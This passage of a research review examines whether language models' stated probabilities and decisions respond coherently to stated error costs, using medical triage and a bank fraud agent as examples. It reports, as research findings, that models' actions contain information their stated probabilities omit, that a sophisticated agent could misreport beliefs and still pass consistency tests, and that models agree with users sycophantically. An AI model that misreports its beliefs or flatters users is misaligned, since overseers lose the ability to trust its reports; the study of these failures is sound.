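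The implied ratios usually moved in the right direction, but how far they moved depended on the model. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to reach the target, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning the most likely to undershoot, and Llama 4 Scout the most likely to overshoot. The implied ratio moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and more often than either for DeepSeek R1. These moves in the wrong direction were more common for the ratio between the two errors than for the cost of deferring.

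Shifts in the wrong direction are harder to explain than shifts that are too small. Cautious adjustment, a flat payoff curve or extra weight on accuracy could each make a shift too small, but none would reverse it. Some reversals may be estimation errors, because when the prompt gave costs, the best-fitting cost ratio matched only 74% to 77% of each model's decisions.

An implied ratio also does not show whether a threshold or a belief moved. The main analysis used probabilities from prompts that mentioned no costs, so the method would assign the same ratio of nine to a model that moved its belief as to one that moved its threshold. The researchers also repeated the analysis with probabilities that the models gave after seeing the costs. The implied ratios changed little for GPT-5 and rather more for Llama.

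### Newer models in emergency triage

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, July 2026) applied a similar method to GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, two sizes of DeepSeek V4, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning. The models judged 1,248 versions of medical cases and decided whether to send the patient to an emergency department. The stated cost of a missed emergency ranged from a tenth of the cost of an unnecessary referral to a hundred times as much, which moved the threshold for referral from 91% down to 1%.

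GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models also did so across most of the range when they reasoned first, but their thresholds barely moved without reasoning. This fits the earlier difference between GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning. It fits the exam experiment less well, because the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly responded to penalties there. Reasoning seems to help models use stated costs in some tasks, but it may not in others.

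Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 behaved more like the people in payoff experiments. At every level of reasoning they moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the cost ratio was 0.1 or 100. Trouble converting the cost ratio into a threshold is probably not the main reason, because the results were similar when Yamin, Kelly and colleagues stated the probability threshold directly. The models may have kept applying their own priorities, or used a different probability when deciding from the one they reported.

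Undershooting at the extremes could also be partly an artefact. A ratio of 100 implies a threshold of 1%, and a ratio of 30 implies about 3%. Only cases that a model rates between 1% and 3% can distinguish the two thresholds, and if there are few such cases, the estimate depends heavily on each of them.

The triage study also shows how stating the costs can improve a model's choices in a way that moving a threshold cannot. Ramaswamy and colleagues had earlier found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service from OpenAI, caught 48% of clear emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other cases, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.2. GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, ranked the same cases much better when asked for probabilities. Its ROC curve had an area of at least 0.95, which means a d' of at least 2.3 under the usual bell-curve assumptions. With a d' of 2.3, a 10% false-alarm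 rate should go with a hit rate of about 85%. Too much reluctance to refer patients can therefore explain only part of the service's missed emergencies.

When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as costly as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Catching more emergencies by moving along an ROC curve always adds some unnecessary referrals, so stating the costs seems to have brought the model's choices closer to its own probabilities as well as changing its threshold. The analysis included only 64 clear emergencies, all variations on a smaller set of cases written by doctors, and the researchers could not reproduce the exact version of the service that Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested.

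### The costs a model reports

The bank would not need to infer a model's costs if the model could report the ones it was using. Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked their four models to assign numbers to the three costs, both for each medical problem in general and for particular patients. The models tended to report a much higher cost for missed diagnoses, relative to false alarms, than their choices implied. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched those implied by its stated probabilities under each of three sets of costs.

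| Model | Costs the model reported in general | Costs inferred from its choices | Costs inferred after it was given its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The inferred costs have an advantage over the reported costs because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used to test them. A model that nearly always defers is also easy to fit. In the diabetes task, the inferred costs for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning matched 99% of its decisions, while its reported costs matched none.

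The wording of the question also matters, because the prompt asked what the relative costs *should* be. A model could sensibly answer that a missed diagnosis should count ten times as much as a false alarm while counting it only twice as much in its own choices. People's ideals and habits differ in the same way. The mismatch shows that the bank can't rely on the agent's account of its priorities, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can't describe how it decides.

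### Giving a model its own probability

For the experiment in the last column of the table, Yamin, Tang and colleagues took the probability that a model had given for a patient, added it to the prompt in a new conversation and asked for a diagnosis again. The model deferred less, the inferred costs changed substantially, and its decisions became much easier to explain with a single set of costs. If the model had already been combining its estimate with a fixed set of costs, its choices should have stayed the same, because neither the evidence nor the estimate had changed.

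Supplying the *true* probability had a similar effect. The researchers predicted how much each model's losses would fall if the new number replaced its belief and its costs stayed fixed. The predictions failed. Their correlation with the actual reductions was −0.26, and it rose to 0.75 when the researchers allowed the costs to change as well. For prompts that stated costs, the correlation was 0.56 when the predictions held beliefs fixed and assumed that the model fully adopted the stated costs. It rose to 0.91 when they used the costs that the model seemed to have adopted. The correlations of 0.75 and 0.91 are high partly because the researchers estimated the new costs from the same decisions whose results they were predicting, which they did not do for the −0.26.

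Here, information about the facts changed what looked like the model's values. This raises a problem for any method that treats belief and costs as separate parts of a decision, because such methods assume that an experimenter can change one without changing the other.

The model may not have used any particular probability when it first made the diagnosis. It might have matched the patient to a familiar pattern, or followed a habit of deferring on medical questions, and worked out a probability only when asked for one. In that case, the first set of inferred costs describes the model's choices but not how it reached them.

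The model may also have mistaken its own estimate for independent evidence. The prompt described the probability as one that "has been estimated", without saying by whom. Suppose half of all payments are fraudulent, and the payment agent rates a payment at 30% and then reads that the chance of fraud has been estimated at 30%. If it treats the second figure as independent evidence, it will multiply odds of 3 to 7 by odds of 3 to 7, giving 9 to 49, or a credence of 16%. With errors that cost one unit and referrals that cost 0.2, it would have referred the payment at 30% but will pass it at 16%. A researcher who still assumes a credence of 30% will wrongly conclude that the agent now treats a referral as costing more than 0.3, when only its belief has changed.

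A third possibility is that the model read the question differently. To measure deferral, the researchers asked, "Can you make a decision" about whether the patient is likely to have the condition. Someone who has just read that the probability is 30% can easily say yes, because that number is enough to answer the question. They could do so without changing their belief or their view of the costs.

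To help tell these possibilities apart, the bank could ask the agent for its probability again after supplying the 30%. An agent that counted its own estimate twice should now report about 16%, while one that only read the question differently should still report 30%.

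## Do stated probabilities stay fixed when only the costs change?

The most direct way to check whether a belief has changed is to ask for the probability with and without the new costs. Psychologists have asked people similar questions for decades. The probabilities people state often change with the stakes, but it is less clear that their beliefs change too.

### Severe outcomes and people's estimates

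*From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) describes a study of how people interpret phrases such as "a slight chance". Most people gave the phrase a higher probability when it referred to gastric disturbances than when it referred to skin cancer. Stomach trouble is more common, and people interpret a vague phrase partly by how common the outcome is. But people who thought they were equally likely to get either condition gave the higher probability to skin cancer, the more severe outcome.

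Weber's explanation is that one error does more harm than the other. A patient who underestimates a cancer risk may skip check-ups and die, while one who overestimates it wastes a few appointments. When a phrase could mean several numbers, people tend to choose the one that would do less harm if it were wrong.

The same lean appears in judgements that involve no probabilities. Birnbaum and Stegner gave people conflicting estimates of a used car's value and asked for its true value. People acting for the buyer gave more weight to the low estimates, and those acting for the seller gave more to the high ones. In Weber's illustration, a trusted mechanic values a Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the average is $2,150. A buyer might shift this down by a quarter of the $500 gap, to $2,025, and a seller might shift it up by the same amount, to $2,275,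 though both have the same information about the car.

If Weber is right, a severity effect should disappear when overestimates and underestimates cost the same, and reverse when overestimates cost more. The effect would also not prove that anyone's belief had moved, because the patient may be stating a higher probability than they believe, just as the shop's forecaster announced 106.7 while expecting 100.

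A vague phrase leaves a lot of room for stated probabilities to shift with the costs of error. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, removed the vagueness by showing people an objective display of the probability. People still judged a severe event more likely than a milder one when they could control the event. Harris and colleagues favoured unequal losses over an intrinsic bias as the explanation. The role of control fits this explanation, because underestimating a danger does little harm if nobody could have done anything about it.

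*Unrealistic comparative optimism* describes an experiment about a farmer's daughter who picks an apple at random. Participants saw a grid in which some cells stood for bad apples. They thought she was more likely to pick a bad apple if the bad ones were fatally poisonous than if they were merely sour. Because the pick was random, the poison could not be evidence about which apple she would choose.

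*Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* also found the effect among professional weather forecasters in Southeast Asia, including when they turned other people's warnings into numerical probabilities. The forecasters did not seem to know they were doing it, although the study was not designed to test their awareness. Unequal losses would explain the pattern, but the study did not test this explanation.

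Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed a different cause. Having a stake in an outcome is arousing, and people may mistake the arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. This should raise the estimated probability of good and bad outcomes alike, and in four studies Vosgerau found evidence that it did. But FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, by de Molière and Harris in 2016. They could not reproduce Vosgerau's results, and their meta-analysis favoured no effect.

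Unequal losses do not explain everything. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed people a chart of an asset's past prices and paid them for predicting a later price accurately. They also received an award that rose with the price for some people and fell with it for others. Those who gained from high prices predicted higher prices, although a cautious person would have predicted lower ones, to earn the accuracy bonus if the award turned out small. The size of the accuracy bonus made no difference. If people had been knowingly shading their predictions, a larger bonus should have made them shade less. Like Qiao's urn experiment, this suggests that payoffs can sometimes move the belief itself. Here the belief moved towards the outcome people wanted, whereas severity effects go towards the outcome they feared.

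### Two hundred cases with the costs changed

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues tested this on language models at a larger scale. They took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as credit-card default, hospital readmission, phishing websites and wildfires, and turned each case into a short description. In one case, the event is a 27-year-old student dropping out of university. The student entered ranked 120th out of 200, has no scholarship and has passed none of nine first-year courses.

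Each model first gave a probability from the evidence alone, its reference belief, and then a second probability along with its decision. The decision prompts used five pairs of costs and described each pair in eight ways. Some descriptions involved paying for an intervention or insurance, some a bet or a traded contract, and some a choice between a fixed fee and a payment that depended on the event. Two stated only a ratio, without amounts. With two repetitions, there were 16,000 decision prompts for each style of prompting.

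The models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the largest with 12 billion parameters. The researchers chose small models because many organisations need to run models on their own hardware. The results may not apply to the most capable models, which are much larger.

The experiment measures two kinds of failure separately. The *belief distortion error* is the average distortion across all prompts, and the second measure is the share of actions that contradict the probability given in the same answer, under the stated costs.

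A model's answers vary from one conversation to the next, so even a model that ignored the costs completely would show some distortion. If σD is the standard deviation of a probability given with a decision and σR is that of a single reference answer, the average absolute difference due to sampling alone is

floor = √(2/π) × √(σD² + σR²/5)

The second variance is divided by five because the reference belief is an average of five answers. If both standard deviations are 0.10, the floor is about 0.09. The researchers measured the spreads by asking the same questions again, and removed the floor as follows:

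excess = √(distortion² − floor²)

A measured distortion of 0.20 would therefore leave an excess of 0.18. The subtraction uses squares because independent sources of variation add that way. The subtraction is approximate, partly because the models tended to give round numbers, and about half of the repeated answers were identical.

The untrained models' excess distortion was 0.16 to 0.24 when they answered immediately, and 0.10 to 0.27 when they reasoned first or saw a worked example. They also misused the costs when choosing actions. When they answered immediately, between a quarter and half of their actions contradicted the probability they had just given. Reasoning cut this share to between 5% and 8% for the largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models, but it was still 15% to 50% for the smaller models.

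The researchers reduced both failures by fine-tuning each model on examples that paired its own reference belief with the action that followed from it. This taught the models to be consistent rather than to forecast better. After training on short answers without reasoning, excess distortion fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. Describing the costs in an unfamiliar way raised it by at most 0.02, but an unfamiliar subject doubled or tripled it. The improvement in actions carried over well to new subjects but less well to new descriptions of the costs. The models may therefore have learned partly what probabilities to give in familiar subjects, and not only a general rule that costs shouldn't change a probability.

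Training on worked reasoning produced the most consistent actions but was less reliable at keeping beliefs stable. For the largest model in each family, this training did little better than asking the untrained model to reason.

### Which way did the probabilities move?

An absolute difference gives the size of a change but not its direction. If one agent raises half of its 30% estimates to 50% and lowers the other half to 10%, its average distortion is 0.20. A second agent that raises all of its 30% estimates to 50% has the same average distortion, but only the second agent has become more suspicious overall.

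The direction in which stated probabilities move matters because the belief-mover theory predicts a specific one. The table shows what a belief-mover would report at each of the five cost pairs for a case with a reference belief of 30%. A threshold-mover would report 30% at all five.

| Cost of a false positive : cost of a false negative | Decision threshold | Belief-mover's report |
|---|---|---|
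| 10 : 1 | 91% | 4% |
| 10 : 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 : 10 | 17% | 68% |
| 1 : 10 | 9% | 81% |

The belief-mover's average distortion over these five rows is 0.27, which is the top of the range for the untrained models. The measured changes are therefore large enough that some of the models could have moved their beliefs by much of the cost ratio, but the changes could equally be in no particular direction.

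Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues do not report signed changes, even in their appendix. They also ran equal-cost prompts but do not report those results separately. These prompts would be a useful control because they mention actions and costs, but even a model that shifts its beliefs when costs are unequal should not shift them here. If distortion were just as large with equal costs, the likely cause would be the extra text or the need to make a decision, not the unequal costs. The researchers plan to release the models' outputs, so others should be able to do both analyses.

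Some of the prompts also gave the models a reason to change their estimates. In one version, a bookmaker offers a bet on whether the student will drop out. The stake is 100 and the net win is 1,000, which is fair if the chance of dropping out is 9%. A model might reasonably take these odds as evidence that dropping out is unlikely. The insurance premiums and contract prices carry similar hints. In every case the price is fair at a probability equal to the decision threshold, so a model that used prices as evidence would move its estimate towards the middle column of the table. A belief-mover would move its estimate the other way. At costs of 1 to 10, using the bookmaker's odds as evidence lowers a 30% estimate towards 9%, while a belief-mover raises it to 81%. The distortion measure counts both changes as errors, and they could cancel in an average of signed changes. The direction of a change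 would be easiest to interpret in the prompts that state only a ratio between the costs of the two errors, because those prompts give no such hints.

### Does the stated probability drive the choice?

Suppose the payment agent reports 30% at every cost ratio. That is reassuring only if the reported number is related to how the agent decides. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues set out two conditions for such a relationship and tested whether models' stated probabilities meet them.

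The first is that the agent's actions add no information about the outcome beyond its stated probability. Suppose the agent gives a set of payments a 30% probability of fraud. If 45% of those it blocks turn out to be fraudulent but only 20% of those it passes do, the agent was acting on information that its 30% left out.

The other requirement is that choices move consistently with the stated probability. With two actions, this means the agent should block a larger share of the payments it rates as riskier. With a third action, such as referring a payment to a human, the share of referrals can rise and then fall as the stated probability increases. The researchers therefore give each action a score between 0 and 1 for how much better it is when the condition is present, and require the average score to rise from each group of cases to the next.

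Suppose the agent passes 80% of low-risk payments and refers 20%. It passes 30% of medium-risk payments, refers 60% and blocks 10%. It passes 5% of high-risk payments, refers 35% and blocks 60%. If passing scores 0, referring 0.5 and blocking 1, the average score rises with risk from 0.10 to 0.40 to 0.78, so the agent meets the condition. The test uses whichever set of scores makes the smallest rise as large as possible, and the agent fails if every set produces a fall.

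Yamin, Tang and colleagues applied both tests to the same four models and four medical problems as in their work on implied costs, with 200 patients per problem. They asked for probabilities and diagnoses in separate conversations so that neither answer could influence the other. In all 16 combinations of model and problem, the diagnosis contained information about the patient that the stated probability did not.

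To see how much the diagnosis added to the stated probability, they predicted each patient's true condition from the probability alone, then from both. Adding the diagnosis reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other three models. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16%, and smallest for children's fevers, at 2%. Some of this reduction could come from rounding. If a model says 30% whenever its estimate is between 25% and 35%, its diagnosis may show whether the estimate was closer to 25% or 35%.

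The models did better on the other condition. Choices rose strictly with the stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations, and in six more the results were consistent with choices that never fell as it rose. Only Llama on fevers clearly failed, and by a small margin.

Neither test can detect an agent that responds to changed costs by shifting its belief equally in every case. Its choices depend only on its original estimate plus a constant, so its reference belief still contains all the information behind those choices, and it still blocks more of the payments it rates as riskier. The tests check whether a stated probability summarizes the agent's information well, which it can do even if it is consistently too high or too low. Yamin, Tang and colleagues also point out that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass both tests.

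The researchers separately checked whether asking for the probability in another way changed it. One version told the model that it would be scored by squared error, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. If a model normally shaded its estimates towards the safer mistake, as Weber thinks people do, this instruction might remove the shading. For both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek, the answers changed by about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's changed much more. These prompts described no costs for the diagnosis itself, so the results do not show how the models would have answered if told that an error would be costly.

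### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder infer a belief from 16 answers instead of relying on one. For each of 500 cases in every subject, they asked three questions about how likely the event was and 13 that called for a decision. Twelve of the decision questions gave a particular threshold, either directly or through a bet or the ratio of error costs.

Write z for the belief that they inferred for a case, and q for the probability that the model acts. For each decision prompt, they fitted

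ln[q/(1 − q)] = α + β × ln[z/(1 − z)]

Here β describes how sharply the choice responds to the belief. The model is equally likely to act or not when the log-odds of z is −α/β, which is the threshold implied by its choices. If α is 4.4 and β is 2, for example, the threshold is −2.2, or a belief of 10%. The researchers could compare this threshold with the one in the instructions.

The thresholds of GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models plotted, closely matched the instructions and were similar across the three ways of stating the problem. Those of Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B matched the instructions less closely and depended more on the wording. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision, which might just be risk aversion.

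In the most capable models, the plain numerical probability was also a good measure of the inferred belief. On its own, it had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. It was a much poorer measure in weak models.

These results make some kinds of distortion unlikely in the strongest models. If stating the costs had greatly raised a model's probabilities for some patients and lowered them for others, its answers to the probability questions would not have predicted its decisions so well. Giving each case a second hidden number did not improve the predictions either. But these results would not reveal a uniform shift in belief, for the same reason as in signal detection theory. An agent that acts at 50% and adds 2.2 to the log-odds of every case has the same α of 4.4 and β of 2 as the example above.

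The agreement between wordings is evidence that the agent isn't counting the costs twice. When the prompt states a 10% threshold outright, there are no costs to distort the agent's belief, so it should act at 10%. When the prompt gives a nine-to-one cost ratio instead, an agent that both lowered its threshold and raised its beliefs would act at about 1%. The closer the two implied thresholds are, the less double-counting there can be.

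Smolin and Wilder also found that stated probabilities vary for a reason unrelated to the stakes. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model's answer can therefore move away from its reference belief just because the model reasoned differently the second time.

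The bank could use this to make its own test more precise. It could let the agent reason about a payment before mentioning any costs, copy the conversation, and then state equal costs in one copy and nine-to-one costs in the other. If half of the variance in the answers comes from the reasoning, sharing the reasoning halves the variance of the difference between the two answers. But this design would miss any distortion of belief that costs might cause by steering the reasoning, so the bank would also need to run some tests with the costs stated first.

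### When a warning is evidence

A prompt that mentions a catastrophe may give evidence about its probability as well as its cost. If a bank employee writes that missing this fraud would ruin the company, the agent may infer that the payment already looked suspicious. Raising its estimate of the probability of fraud would then be ordinary learning.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the rise that a warning justifies. The log-odds of fraud should increase by

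ln[P(warning | fraud) / P(warning | honest)]

If employees attach such warnings to frauds twice as often as to honest payments, a warning should raise the log odds of fraud by ln 2, or 0.69, which moves a 30% estimate to 46%. An estimate of 79% would be justified only if the warnings were about nine times as common among frauds. Comparing an answer with a reference belief from a prompt without a warning can't separate a justified update from distortion, because the two prompts differ in both the costs and what the costs might imply.

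The best control is to tell the agent that the costs were assigned at random. The prompt might explain that a computer drew the cost of missing fraud in this case from 1, 3 and 9 units, without using any information about the payment, and then give the result. Only that number differs between versions. A 9 is equally likely to be drawn for a fraud and for an honest payment, so the agent has no reason to change its stated probability, and any consistent difference between the versions is distortion. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues did not include this explanation in any of their prompts. Smolin and Wilder come closer in their cost prompts by telling the model to "assume" a ratio, which makes the ratio sound less like a fact about the case.

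Swapping which error carries the large penalty would help to identify how the agent's estimate is distorted. If a large penalty makes the agent more alarmed in general, its estimate of fraud should rise whichever error is penalized. If the agent instead moves its belief when it should move only its decision threshold, its estimate should rise when the penalty is for missing a fraud and fall when the penalty is for blocking an honest customer.

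The test also needs a version where the agent *should* change its mind. The bank could use the earlier example of a penalty raised because of a gang. An agent that stays at 30% after a random draw but raises its estimate after hearing about the gang is responding to evidence. One that stays at 30% in both cases may have stopped reading after the payment details.

An experiment with 200 payments could be enough. Suppose the log-odds of the agent's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 from one conversation to the next. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and the average difference over 200 payments has a standard error of 0.05. The bank could easily detect a shift of 0.22, a tenth of what a full belief-mover would show at nine-to-one costs. Answers of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the bank would have to decide beforehand how to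 treat them.

Researchers who study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree too readily with its user, face the same difficulty. A user's opinion may be good evidence, so a model that moves towards it is not necessarily being sycophantic. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) therefore compared three prompts. One contained no opinion, another said that a named third person believed a particular outcome would occur, and the last said that the user believed it.

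For GPT-4o-mini, the third person's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.32, and attributing it to the user added only 0.08, so most of the change could have been a response to the opinion as evidence. For Llama 3.2 3B, the third person's opinion changed the log-odds by only −0.08, but the user's opinion added 0.62. The difference is an imperfect measure of flattery, because a user's opinion about their own affairs may be better evidence than a stranger's.

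Atwell and colleagues also asked each model how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should conclude from those answers. The bank could do the same with warnings. If the agent thinks that employees would warn about 20% of frauds and 10% of honest payments, a warning justifies raising its log-odds of fraud by 0.69. If they rise by 2.20, the other 1.51 is unexplained. This calculation may be too rough to use on its own. Even without anyone's opinion in the prompt, the models' direct answers typically differed by 20 to 45 percentage points from the probabilities their own figures implied. Assigning costs at random avoids this problem, because the bank then knows that the justified change is zero without asking the agent.

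## Does a change in sensitivity mean distorted judgement?

A change in d' does not prove that the stakes have distorted an agent's judgement. An agent with undistorted judgement may look at cases more or less closely when the costs change, and the usual formula can give a different d' when only the criterion has moved. Servajean and Servajean found that GPT-5's d' differed by up to 41% between risk prompts, but that difference alone does not establish distortion. Nor would a constant d' rule it out, since a uniform shift in belief leaves d' unchanged.

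### When a closer look is worth the cost

Economists who study *rational inattention*, a theory that goes back to work by Christopher Sims in 2003, assume that attention takes effort. So a person or machine should examine a case more closely only if the better decisions are worth the extra effort.

Suppose the payment agent can glance at a payment, which gives it a d' of 1, or also read the customer's history, which raises its d' to 2. Reading the history takes 0.17 units of computing time per payment, or 17 units per hundred. Half of the payments are fraudulent, and the agent always uses the best criterion for its evidence. The table shows the bank's losses per hundred payments, excluding computing time.

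| Cost of a missed fraud : cost of a wrongful block | Loss after a glance | Loss after reading the history | Saving from reading | Worth 17 units? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 30.9 | 15.9 | 15.0 | No |
| 10 : 10 | 308.5 | 158.7 | 149.9 | Yes |
| 3 : 1 | 44.5 | 25.4 | 19.1 | Yes |
| 9 : 1 | 49.3 | 35.0 | 14.3 | No |
| 100 : 1 | 50.0 | 47.6 | 2.4 | No |

When both errors become ten times as costly, the decision threshold stays at 50%, but reading the history becomes well worth the effort. A sensible agent's d' should therefore rise from 1 to 2.

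When only one of the costs is raised, so that the ratio is nine to one, reading the history saves less than it did at equal costs. This is because the agent can limit the bank's losses to 50 units per hundred payments by blocking everything. At a hundred to one, the agent hardly needs to look at the payments.

If reading cost 14.5 units per hundred payments instead of 17, the agent would read the histories when the two errors were equally costly and stop reading them after the change of insurer. Its d' would fall from 2 to 1 even though a missed fraud had become nine times as costly, and stopping would be the right policy.

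### Testing whether mistakes are worth making

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) develops a test of whether a pattern of mistakes fits this kind of trade-off. Like signal detection theory, the test requires only the agent's choices and the true outcomes, and the tester does not have to know what attention costs.

One condition, from work by Caplin and Daniel Martin, applies within a single set of costs. It requires that the bank could not reduce its losses by switching every payment that received one action to the other. At nine-to-one costs, frauds must make up at least 10% of blocked payments and at most 10% of passed ones. An agent with a d' of 2 that left its criterion at zero would fail, because 16% of the payments it passed would be frauds and the bank would lose less by blocking them all.

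The other condition compares different sets of error costs. It requires that the agent could not reduce its total losses by swapping how much attention it gives under each set. The swap uses the same two levels of attention, so the total cost of attention stays the same, provided that cost does not itself depend on the error costs.

Suppose the agent had a d' of 2 when each error cost one unit and a d' of 1 when each cost ten. Its losses per hundred payments would be 15.9 and 308.5, or 324.4 in total. If it had swapped the two, using the higher d' for the costlier payments, its losses would have been 30.9 and 158.7, or 189.6 in total. Its choice therefore can't be justified, however much effort each level of attention took. But a fall in d' from 2 to 1 after the change of insurer passes the test, because losses total 65.2 as things stand and would total 65.9 if the two values were swapped.

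### A network trained with unequal penalties

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, applied these conditions to CheXNeXt, a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained it repeatedly on 112,120 images, varying the penalty for errors on images with pneumonia.

Unequal penalties reward inflated scores, just as an uneven scoring rule would lead the payment agent to report 79% when its credence is 30%. The network's scores rose by almost exactly the amount that minimizes the expected penalty, so they met the first condition but were badly misleading as probabilities.

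Caplin and colleagues then corrected for this shift and found that the weights had also slightly changed what the network learned. Even under penalties that put 99% of the weight on pneumonia cases, networks trained with a weight of 70% had a lower average loss (0.01365) than those trained with a weight of 99% (0.01370). This result contradicts a simple model in which training always picks the best option from a fixed set. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) examines that model in people.

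The change in sensitivity is compatible with a model in which some things are costlier to learn than others. Support for that model is modest, since the estimates met the second condition but only 53% of the resampled data sets did. The "costs" are only a way of describing the training and need not correspond to computing time.

The bank does not retrain its agent when it changes insurer. To pay more attention, the agent has to reason for longer or look up more records.

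### Do language models try harder when more is at stake?

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 1,305 tasks preceded by various short messages. Threatening a loss of money consistently made the answers longer. It also tended to improve their quality more than promising a reward did, but the effects of encouraging messages on quality were mixed overall. Messages that called the task pointless made answers shorter and worse.

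This is weak evidence that models think harder when the stakes are higher. Nahum and colleagues measured the length of visible answers from models that do not produce a separate chain of reasoning first, and used another language model to grade the answers' quality. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that neither tips nor threats had a meaningful overall effect on accuracy on difficult benchmarks. Accuracy on some individual questions changed dramatically, but unpredictably.

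*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite in Alibaba's Qwen model. It multiplied the hypothetical stakes in a set of economic choices by 10, 100 and 1,000, and the model's choices became less consistent with any stable set of preferences as the stakes grew. If the model had been saving its effort for important decisions, its choices should have become more consistent.

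Even if higher stakes did lead to more reasoning, d' would rise only if the reasoning helped. It helped a great deal in *Late but Valuable* (2026), which tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1,200 artificial problems about when to stop and decide. Turning on reasoning cut the model's average shortfall relative to the best decision from 0.268 to 0.057, although raising the effort setting further brought no detectable gain. But on questions that mainly require knowledge, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that o4-mini could use more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy.

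Reasoning can also move the criterion. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) measured how often four models complied with harmful requests and refused harmless ones. With reasoning turned on, three leaned towards complying too much and one towards refusing too much. None consistently improved on both kinds of error.

More effort may also change the evidence an agent has. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gave models programming tasks in which the project's history sometimes contained the correct solution. GPT-5.6-sol read that solution in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. A payment agent with more time might likewise find an investigator's verdict in the customer's file. Its d' would then rise even if it judged the original evidence no better than before.

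A paragraph about high stakes could lower d' just by making the prompt longer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra context made models reason less and answer less accurately. Telling them to check everything again narrowed the gap. To control for this, the bank should add an equally long paragraph about something unimportant to its low-stakes prompts.

### When a moved criterion looks like lost sensitivity

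The formula d' = z(H) − z(FA) assumes that the evidence varies as much among frauds as among honest payments. Frauds may well vary more, because some are blatant and others look almost exactly like honest payments.

Suppose the evidence of fraud has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for honest payments, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for frauds. The agent blocks payments whose evidence is above a criterion k, measured here from the honest mean. With k at 1, it blocks 75% of frauds and 16% of honest payments. The z-scores of these rates are 0.67 and −1, so the computed d' is 1.67. If the agent lowers k to 0, it blocks 91% of frauds and 50% of honest payments. The z-scores are then 1.33 and 0, so the computed d' is 1.33.

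The agent appears to have lost a fifth of its sensitivity, but neither distribution has moved. The reason is that lowering k by one unit raises z(FA) by one and z(H) by only 1/1.5, or 0.67. In general,

computed d' = (2 − k)/1.5 + k = 1.33 + k/3

Lowering the criterion therefore makes sensitivity appear to fall, and raising it makes sensitivity appear to rise. If honest payments were the more variable group, the direction would reverse. Since GPT-5's criterion moved a long way between risk prompts, this effect could have produced some of the changes in its d'.

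The ROC curve helps detect the problem. On z-score axes, the agent's points lie on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation for honest payments divided by the standard deviation for frauds. Here the slope is 1/1.5, or 0.67, whereas equal spreads would give a slope of one. But if the bank has only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate at each of two cost ratios, it has just two points, and a straight line can pass through any two points. The bank then cannot tell a real loss of sensitivity from a slope below one.

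The bank can get more points on the curve by testing several cost ratios, but a better method is to have the agent rate every payment on a scale, such as one to six, under each set of costs. Each boundary between adjacent ratings acts as a stricter or looser criterion, so six ratings give five points. The bank can then draw a curve for each set of costs and see whether one lies below the other.

If s is the slope, a measure called d_a allows for the unequal spreads:

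d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(FA)]

d_a is the distance between the means divided by the square root of the average of the two variances, and it equals d' when the spreads are equal. In the example, it is 1.57 at both criteria. The bank could also use the area under the ROC curve, which does not require bell curves if computed directly from the ratings. Here the area is 87%, wherever the agent puts its criterion.

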